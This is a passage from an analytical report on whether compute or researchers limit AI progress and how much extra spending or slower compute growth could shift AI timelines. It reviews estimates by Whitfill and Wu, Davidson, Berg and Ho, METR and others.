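If the company can hire ten times the researchers this year but can only double its compute, output rises 4.2-fold with ρ at −0.2 and 3.3-fold with ρ at −1. The ceilings also double, to 64 and 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research keeps its share of that capacity, the industry's ceiling also rises 3.3-fold a year, or about 36-fold in three years. A ceiling that would stop a sudden burst of research within months would therefore do much less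 to limit a budget increase spread over several years.

The formula also works in the other direction. A company that cannot find more researchers eventually gains little from more chips.

Current spending gives some idea of whether researchers or compute limits progress more today. If a company allocates its money efficiently, an extra dollar achieves the same whichever input it buys. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. Compute made up at least 61% of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026. On this reasoning, 10% more compute would raise its research effort by about 6%, and 10% more of everything else, including researchers, would raise it by at most about 4%.

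That is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's compute bill includes final training runs and its own use of Claude, and because the company may want to hire people it can't find. The unequal weights change the ceilings a lot. With a weight of 0.6 on compute and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling on adding researchers falls from 32 to 13, while the ceiling on adding compute rises to 98. So any exact figure for a ceiling is not very reliable, even if the value of ρ is right.

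### Two readings of the same spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI laboratories bought. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

They assumed that each laboratory tries to do its research as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory with a σ of 2 should raise its compute per employee by roughly 20%, and one with a σ of 0.5 by roughly 5%. They could therefore estimate σ by comparing relative prices with compute per employee.

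In the baseline estimate, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories had increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than its relative price had fallen.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative version counts experiments instead of FLOP. As the largest models grow, a test close to their size needs more compute, so this version measures how many such near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers produces no extra progress without more experiments.

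The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while the largest model comes to need ten times as many FLOP. A laboratory that keeps running the same number of near-frontier experiments per researcher must then buy ten times the compute per researcher. If we measure compute in FLOP, the laboratory bought ten times as much per researcher when the price halved, so compute seems to be replacing researchers. If we measure it in near-frontier experiments, the laboratory bought the same number per researcher even though each one cost five times as much, so researchers seem to need a fixed number of experiments.

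Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version of their estimate. The version that accounts for the size of training runs has weaker data than the baseline, which uses raw compute. But accounting for size changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The alternative has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, a fraction taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong fraction wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, as they acknowledge. After the calculation accounts for training compute, only the number of employees can vary with prices. A σ near zero then means that staffing didn't follow relative prices, but it can't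 show how laboratories traded people against experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
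| Local wages in place of laboratory wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar. However, a value of 0.89 would make researchers and computing power complements rather than substitutes, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

### The trouble with wages

The method treats wages as given for each laboratory, but when laboratories all want more researchers, they push wages up, so wages are partly a result of the hiring they are supposed to explain. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers to predict what each laboratory had to pay, and the estimates changed little. A fast-growing laboratory may also be unable to hire as many people as it wants at the going wage, in which case its mix of staff and chips is not the one it would choose at that wage.

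The wage figures are partly guesses. DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs up to 2023, and OpenAI's give them for 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If company shares became a larger part of pay over time, the data would understate how much researchers' pay rose. The headcounts also include sales and administrative staff, and the model treats all researchers as equally good.

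The data on compute prices have a similar problem. Whitfill and Wu measured the cost of a FLOP, but better algorithms also reduce how many FLOP a given experiment needs, so the cost of that experiment fell faster than the data suggest. Correcting for this would lower the baseline estimate towards 1. It would not change the alternative version, because better algorithms make final training runs more efficient too.

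Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest better ways to measure σ. A company could randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Those three answers would be enough to calculate λ, α and σ, but doublings are too small to reveal much about σ. With equal weights and no duplicated work, doubling the researchers raises output by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 33% if it is −1. No manager could tell 40% from 41%, yet if ρ is −0.2, adding researchers alone can never raise output above 32 times its starting level, while if ρ is 0 there is no ceiling. Questions about tenfold changes would separate the cases better, but few managers have seen a tenfold change in one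 input alone.

### The case against a strict ceiling

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, people who argued about compute bottlenecks borrowed values of σ from other industries. A study of American manufacturing found a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital. With equal weights, that would cap research at roughly six times its current pace, however many researchers joined. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, puts the usual economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which imply caps of about 2 to 100 times the current pace. Davidson thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck in AI.

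One of his reasons is that economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Applying the formula to a larger budget for human researchers requires less extrapolation, since that might change the ratio tenfold at most.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to show more substitution, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson adds that AI systems doing research could reorganise their work in days or weeks, much faster than a company that had hired thousands of people.

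AI researchers can also save compute in ways that have no close equivalent in a factory. They can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. Algorithmic progress that improves the final model also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

Those who believe in the bottleneck can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against a strict limit for the whole field, but it is weaker for a single company, which can run as many near-frontier experiments as before if its research compute grows as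 fast as its largest training run. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times what its final training runs used, enough for up to 900 runs at a hundredth of their combined size.

Past growth in compute and staff is also evidence against very low values of σ when compute is measured in FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. If researchers and raw compute were strong complements, researchers would by now be the scarce input and extra chips would be nearly worthless, but laboratories are spending most of their research budgets on compute.

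Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. His argument rests partly on a premise many of his opponents would reject, which is that a ceiling below ten times the current pace seems implausible to him. But where ρ falls within that range matters little for a budget. Ten times the researchers on fixed compute would produce 2.8 times the output if ρ were −0.2 and 3.2 times if it were 0. The added researchers would increase output much less if ρ were close to −1.

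### Methods that pay off only at large scale

σ describes the need for experiment compute while researchers are looking for a better method. Compute can also limit progress after they have found one, because some methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. A company gets the full benefit of these methods only if its training runs keep growing.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small Transformer to see how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half. The improvements also overlapped. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, they produced a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for changes that the experiments left out, total progress at small scale came to less than a hundredfold.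 *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, had used data on published models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. To explain the gap, they extrapolated that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the scale of notable models in 2023.

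| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| More training data relative to model size ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both matter more as training runs grow. If this is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from using two old ones at ever larger scale. This dependence on scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise, because a method that looks mediocre in a small test could be excellent in a large run.

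However, the 352-fold figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which Epoch AI notes used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gains if the measured difference in slope is wrong by 25%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested their own data for this kind of effect and found almost none. Their result isn't decisive either, because the newest models are usually also the largest, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of greater scale.

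Algorithms have also improved a lot at a fixed and fairly small scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, people who compete to train GPT-2 quickly may find tricks that help with nothing else.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what strong dependence on scale would mean:

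C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves C at 100, because the training runs are too small to use the improvement. Ten times the compute raises C to 1,000, and ten times both raises it to 10,000. Under this formula, a company that spent its whole budget on researchers would gain no capability from their work until it also bought larger training runs.

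They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Laboratories expected their training runs to grow, so their researchers looked for methods that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help at the existing scale. Progress might then slow less than its past dependence on scale suggests, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

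### Better data as a third input

Part of algorithmic progress may come from better data rather than from cleverer designs or larger runs. Anson Ho suspects that better data account for most of the progress. In the Epoch AI review, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. His best guess of tenfold progress a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

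Beren Millidge makes the case for this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Laboratories used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily and add synthetic text, which other models write for the tasks the laboratories care about. Training a small model on a larger one's output can save much compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. However, that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and the method is more useful for catching up with competitors than for getting ahead of them.

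*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in openly available data between 2019 and 2025. Better data contributed more, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Ho is not sure that data can explain everything, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

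If data are that important, asking only about researchers and compute leaves out a large part of the budget. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Ho. Some of that money pays experts to write examples and build practice tasks for models, and producing synthetic data takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time gain, whereas companies may be able to keep buying data for the later stages of training. That kind of progress might depend less on ever larger training runs, though data improvements could also work best in large runs.

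### How much compute did past advances need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many laboratories used at the time.

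The Transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the price in the first section's example, that would cost $40 today. FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central part of the Transformer, used about $620 worth of computing. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run. Some of these still need many chips. ZeRO, which spreads a model across machines, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

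These figures seem hard to reconcile with the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on experiments and other research compute in 2024, but Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers. His totals leave out failed ideas, earlier work that a paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after a model's initial training.

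Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. If a few large advances supplied most of the progress, half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the Transformer's value appeared in training runs hundreds of times larger than all of the original experiments combined.

Compute requirements are also rising. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ FLOP, or $1 million at the same price. A leading laboratory could afford that thousands of times, but most universities could rarely afford it.

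DeepSeek's costs are the best-known evidence that good AI research can be cheap. The company's technical report of December 2024 put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. This shows that a company with efficient methods could train a competitive model for a few million dollars, but the figure doesn't include the cost of finding those methods. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs, and it also omits salaries.

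According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs use a small share of research compute at Chinese companies too. If DeepSeek's share was 10%, like OpenAI's in 2024, its research compute would have cost about $56 million in total. DeepSeek also relied on other people's research. It developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

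### What people in the field guess

Laboratories don't publish experiments that vary researchers and compute separately, so some of the most direct evidence is informed guesswork. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median. Forethought reports that the median guess was six times faster. If so, better researchers would achieve far more with the same chips, but very good researchers are scarce.

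The 2022 survey of AI researchers described earlier also asked about both inputs, although its question about hardware prices implied a larger cut in computing power than its other question did in the number of researchers. Adjusted for that difference, the answers imply that halving computing power would have reduced the field's progress by about half, twice as much as halving the number of researchers. But respondents were considering the computing power used to train released models as well as to run experiments, so their answers overstate its importance to research alone.

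The effect of a large cut in compute is easier to guess than σ, but such guesses don't settle the dispute over ceilings. Someone might guess, for example, that research would go about half as fast with a fifth of the compute. With equal weights and no duplicated work, the formula gives 45% of the original pace if ρ is 0, 42% if it is −0.2 and 33% if it is −1. The guess fits the first two values of ρ about equally well and makes the third less likely.

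## How many years could more spending save, or less spending cost?

Published estimates suggest that a government crash programme could bring a very large training run forward by about two years, and that slower growth in computing power could delay some AI milestones by two to seven years. These estimates cover outcomes that are easier to forecast, such as the size of a training run or the length of task that AI can complete, and none gives a date for an intelligence explosion. Most of them vary computing power rather than money.

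### A national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the US government could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would pool the country's AI chips and spend $244 billion a year for three years, with annual spending at the same share of GDP as NASA's at the peak of Apollo.

| Step | Assumption | Running result |
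|---|---|---|
| Money for hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Computing power bought | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, improving 30% a year | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at full speed |
| Utilisation | Chips achieve 40% of their maximum | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit arithmetic, twice as fast as 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

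GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run would be about 5,700 times as large. Berg and Ho say about 10,000 times, which better matches the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in their headline. In a second estimate, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to US companies and got the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. They calculate that a run on those chips would take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but with the utilisation and number format in the table, it would take about 1.9 × 10²⁹.

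The two-year gain depends on which total is right. The largest known training run by early 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, had used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in summer 2029, about 20 months after the national project would. It would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029, which would reduce the gain to about 15 months.

However, the fourfold trend may not last without a national project. Epoch AI found that in a typical year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and the chips were 1.41 times as fast. Training runs can't keep getting 50% longer every year. If ordinary growth slows as a result, the project's lead would be larger.

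Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They concluded that chips would run short before electricity did.

Berg and Ho's power estimate may be too low, though. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Romeo Dean (2025) expected 100 million H100 equivalents to need about 62 gigawatts in 2027. At that rate, 27 million would need about 17 gigawatts. Much of the difference probably comes from Berg and Ho including the 40% utilisation in their power assumptions, but a chip that achieves 40% of its maximum speed can still draw most of its full power. If the run needed 17 gigawatts, the planned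 gas plants would supply only half of that, and doing the whole run in one place would be much harder.

Much of the two-year gain comes from pooling chips rather than from extra money. On existing trends, US companies would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, so the government would be buying roughly what they would have bought anyway. Pooling the chips would make the largest run four or five times as big even without extra spending, and Berg and Ho think this alone would save about a year.

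### Now that companies spend more than the project would

Private spending has since passed the national project's budget. In *AI fundamentals remain intact despite tech volatility*, the bank UBS estimates AI capital expenditure at $900 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. But that total covers many companies, and OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is only about $50 billion.

OpenAI may nevertheless match the project's computing power in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the company expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. On Dean's figures, 12 gigawatts would power about 19 million H100 equivalents, while the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's calculation buys about 17 million. OpenAI would still need many of its chips to serve customers.

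An extra $244 billion a year would therefore achieve less today than when private spending was lower. It would add 27% to the UBS figure for 2026. If spending grows by a third a year, as UBS expects, and chips improve by 30% a year, the supply of new computing power grows about 1.7-fold a year. A permanent 27% increase would then put the industry at most five months ahead, and less if the extra demand raised chip prices.

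Doing a larger training run two years early doesn't bring an intelligence explosion forward by two years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead means 16 times as much raw compute. But algorithms improve too, perhaps threefold a year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. Sixteen times as much raw compute therefore equals only about 13 months of overall progress, unless the extra chips also speed up the search for better algorithms.

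They might, because the national project's run would occupy the chips for only 100 days, leaving the rest of the year for experiments. It is less clear whether researchers could prepare such a run in time. The run would be about 500 times the size of Grok 3's, and developers normally increase the scale in stages, testing at each one. Berg and Ho point out that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Nobody knows whether a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could take over AI research.

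### How timeline models treat spending

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then forecast when a developer could afford that much. In such a model, higher spending brings the date forward, just as cheaper chips or better algorithms do. Her median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

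Budget growth can vary widely without changing the dates in such a model very much. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older model with an explicit setting for investment growth, gives a historical range of 26% to 151% a year for large training runs between 2015 and 2022. If hardware improves 1.3-fold and algorithms threefold each year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 4.3 years at the lowest rate of investment growth and 3.0 years at the highest.

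In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, spending responds to progress. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a moment called "wakeup", when impressive demonstrations persuade investors to put much more money into AI. Extra money before wakeup could both pay for better AI and bring the investors in sooner. Davidson also modelled AI systems gradually taking over research tasks. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them.

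With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that more recent data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The shift of about a decade reflects both faster growth in compute and faster algorithmic progress, so it doesn't show how much spending contributed.

These models can also understate the budget needed to reach a given date. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later forum post, discusses a case in which a training run uses only about 5% of an organisation's compute budget. The total compute bill would then be about twenty times the cost of the run.

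The GATE model goes further than Davidson's by calculating how much it would be worth investing. The result was $25 trillion immediately, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls dubious even though Epoch AI developed GATE. Investors are unsure of the returns, and new chip factories take time to build. Because GATE leaves out these obstacles, its result shows what would be worth spending if its assumptions were right, and is a poor guide to what extra money would do in practice.

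### The AI Futures Model and a simpler alternative

The AI Futures Project's current model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the August 2026 version, which uses three trends to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need: how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. The model uses revenue only as a sign of how capable AI has become and does not treat it as money that companies can spend on research.

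Budgets enter the model only through two inputs, the modellers' forecasts of the leading company's computing power and of its human staff. The modellers had not updated either forecast since December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, one of the three, said in August that he expected more capital expenditure than he had in December. The new version explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI model, partly so that the group can estimate the effects of policies that would reduce developers' compute.

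A comparison from December 2025 gives some idea of how much the inputs matter. The group's earlier AI 2027 model put a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027, while the new model put it in December 2031. About one of those five years came from assuming slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff, and another came from adding experiment compute as a limit on research. The largest share, about two years, came from expecting AI to speed up research less before reaching the milestone.

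AI 2027 offers a rough check on what spending achieves, because the industry has outspent its aggressive forecast without matching its rate of progress. Its compute supplement assumed that AI data centre spending would reach $600 billion in 2026. UBS's estimate for the year is 50% higher, yet the August update puts actual progress at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The spending figures may not cover the same things, and the scenario depended much more on the leading company's computing power, which Dean expected to grow 3.4-fold a year, than on the industry's total.

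In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Every run assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030 and gradually more slowly after that. Kwa tested how the predicted date responded to each parameter and found that it depended most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how readily better AI turns into more automation.

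Kwa assumes a range for each of his model's parameters, and calls the values "basically educated guesses". They imply that doubling compute would make software research 43% to 84% faster, while doubling the human staff would make it 7% to 27% faster. More compute would also allow larger training runs. But compute in the model already roughly doubles each year in the early 2030s, so doubling it in every year would bring the date forward by at most about a year. The actual gain would be smaller because staff numbers and accumulated research would not be a year ahead as well.

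### What slower growth in compute would cost

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much later AI would reach certain milestones if computing power grew more slowly and the other assumptions stayed the same. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

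Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve in the way the earlier growth equation describes, with experiment compute as the only research input. Once algorithmic progress has settled into a steady rate, this gives

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where research compute covers both experiments and training. The factor e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, with the same algorithms. If e, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

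Whitfill and colleagues checked whether e is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose by about 0.45% for each 1% increase in training compute, and this rate was fairly steady over four orders of magnitude. However, there were only 30 data points, most of them inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

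They then applied OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. On those figures, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The second delay is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

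Week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come two years late. But if the levelling off among the largest models is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, and the delay grows to seven years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a pattern that 30 data points are barely enough to establish.

The model also does not allow for researchers, human or AI, making up for missing compute. Including human researchers changes the result little. Whitfill and colleagues roughly calculate that halving the growth of compute would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change the result much more, but the forecast explicitly excludes a software intelligence explosion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper on the time horizon trend, predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing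 the trend "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

Most of the four-year delay disappears if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. The METR paper starts from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, which is about eight doublings short of month-long tasks. At seven months per doubling, AI reaches month-long tasks in late 2029, after OpenAI's projected slowdown has begun. But the AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that the horizon had recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, AI reaches month-long tasks around August 2027, before the slowdown.

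However, the faster pace may not continue. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning makes up most of their training compute.

Epoch AI's article on lead times also forecasts a slowdown, but in the growth of companies' compute stock rather than in what AI can do. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the article appeared, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Because lead times lengthen with scale, Epoch AI expects one around 2035 instead.

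OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than the article's starting rate, roughly tripling between 2025 and 2026, so the slowdown had not yet shown up in its budget. However, a single year can't refute a forecast about the early 2030s, and money committed in 2026 may buy chips that arrive much later.

### Is 2030 a deadline?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argues that the years up to 2030 are unusually important. AI has improved quickly because companies keep adding computing power and researchers, and Todd thinks neither can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. If he is right, either AI becomes able to speed up AI research by about then, or progress slows considerably. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about training compute, puts the slowdown two years earlier.

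If Todd is right, how much time extra money saves depends heavily on how far AI still has to go when growth slows. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year until 2030 and only doubles annually after that. Before 2030, a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. If AI still needs ten times as much effective compute when the slowdown arrives, getting there takes 3.3 years. A budget increase that would usually save less than a year could then save more than three.

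Kwa's model partly addresses this, because it already includes a slowdown. The human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year, while compute growth slows to twofold a year and then lower. In the median run, AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032, because by then it is doing much of the work that new hires would have done. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down.

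But slower growth in compute and staff is only part of what he means by a wall. Researchers would also have to make no breakthroughs in model design, and companies would have to run out of useful new ways to spend resources. His slowdown is also a fairly gentle test, since compute still almost doubles every year in the early 2030s.

Todd and Kwa therefore disagree more about how much research AI will be doing by 2030 than about money. Kwa assumes AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. If the true share was much lower, the human workforce and the supply of chips would matter for longer, and a slowdown around 2030 would cause a longer delay.

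### What is another $10 billion worth?

A forum discussion in early 2023 tried to estimate the effect of a much smaller sum. It followed *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by Paul Christiano about a training method he had helped develop, in which people rate a model's answers. A critic argued that the method had made ChatGPT possible and that ChatGPT had raised investment in AI by $10 billion. Christiano replied that it would be more useful to ask how much time the money had taken off AI development.

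The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks more likely, because money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly towards general AI than most investment does. He estimated that this would make the money three to five times as effective, and thought a race between Microsoft and Google might increase the effect.

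The two guesses differ mainly because Christiano and the critic disagreed about how useful the money was, and neither had data on that. If investment doubles every year, a permanent increase of 2% to 5% puts the field at most one and a half to four weeks ahead. Christiano's figure fits that range. If each extra dollar counts as three to five dollars, the increase is effectively 6% to 25%, which is worth at most four to 17 weeks and is consistent with the critic's figure.

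Their starting figures were also guesses. Another participant thought the investment total was much too high, because even $50 billion at each of four large companies would pay for about 55,000 new employees per company, and each had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees. A lower total would make $10 billion a larger share of it and increase every estimate that followed.

The same sum would save less time now. If all AI laboratories spend about $190 billion a year on research, the very rough total reached earlier, another $10 billion every year would raise that total by about 5%. If research effort doubles annually, the increase would save at most four weeks, and a single payment of $10 billion would save much less. The maximum time saved would be higher if all the money went to the leading laboratory, provided that laboratory could find enough chips and researchers to spend it on.

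The table brings the main estimates together. Positive numbers mean that the outcome comes earlier.

| Source | Change in budget or compute | Outcome measured | Time gained or lost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | $244 billion a year for three years, with US chips pooled | Training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | +2 years | Chips and power are available for a single run |
| Berg and Ho | Pooling alone, with no extra spending | Size of the largest training run | +1 year | One project can use everyone's chips |
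| AI Futures Project | Slower growth in compute and staff than in AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | −1 year | Median settings of the model |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's compute grows more slowly after 2028 | Month-long tasks, 50% reliability | −4 years | Compute is the only research input |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The same | Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | −7 years | The same |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The same | Week-long tasks, 50% reliability | −2 years, or −7 if returns to compute diminish | The same |
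| Epoch AI | Each tenfold increase in compute adds a year of lead time | Trillion-dollar cluster | −5 years | Investors wait for returns before expanding |
| Christiano's guess | 2% to 5% more total AI investment | Artificial general intelligence | +1 to 2 weeks | Intuition about growth and diminishing returns |
| The critic's guess | The same | The same | +8 to 16 weeks | The money is three to five times as effective as average |

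## What could stop AI spending from growing?

AI spending is more likely to slow down than to stop. The largest technology companies now spend more on data centres and other equipment than their businesses bring in, so they need money from lenders and shareholders to keep growing their spending at the recent pace. Over the next year or so, companies with good credit will probably find money easier to get than data centres, memory and chips. A company can also decide not to use what it has bought, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some training in August and September 2026.

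### Capital expenditure overtakes cash flow

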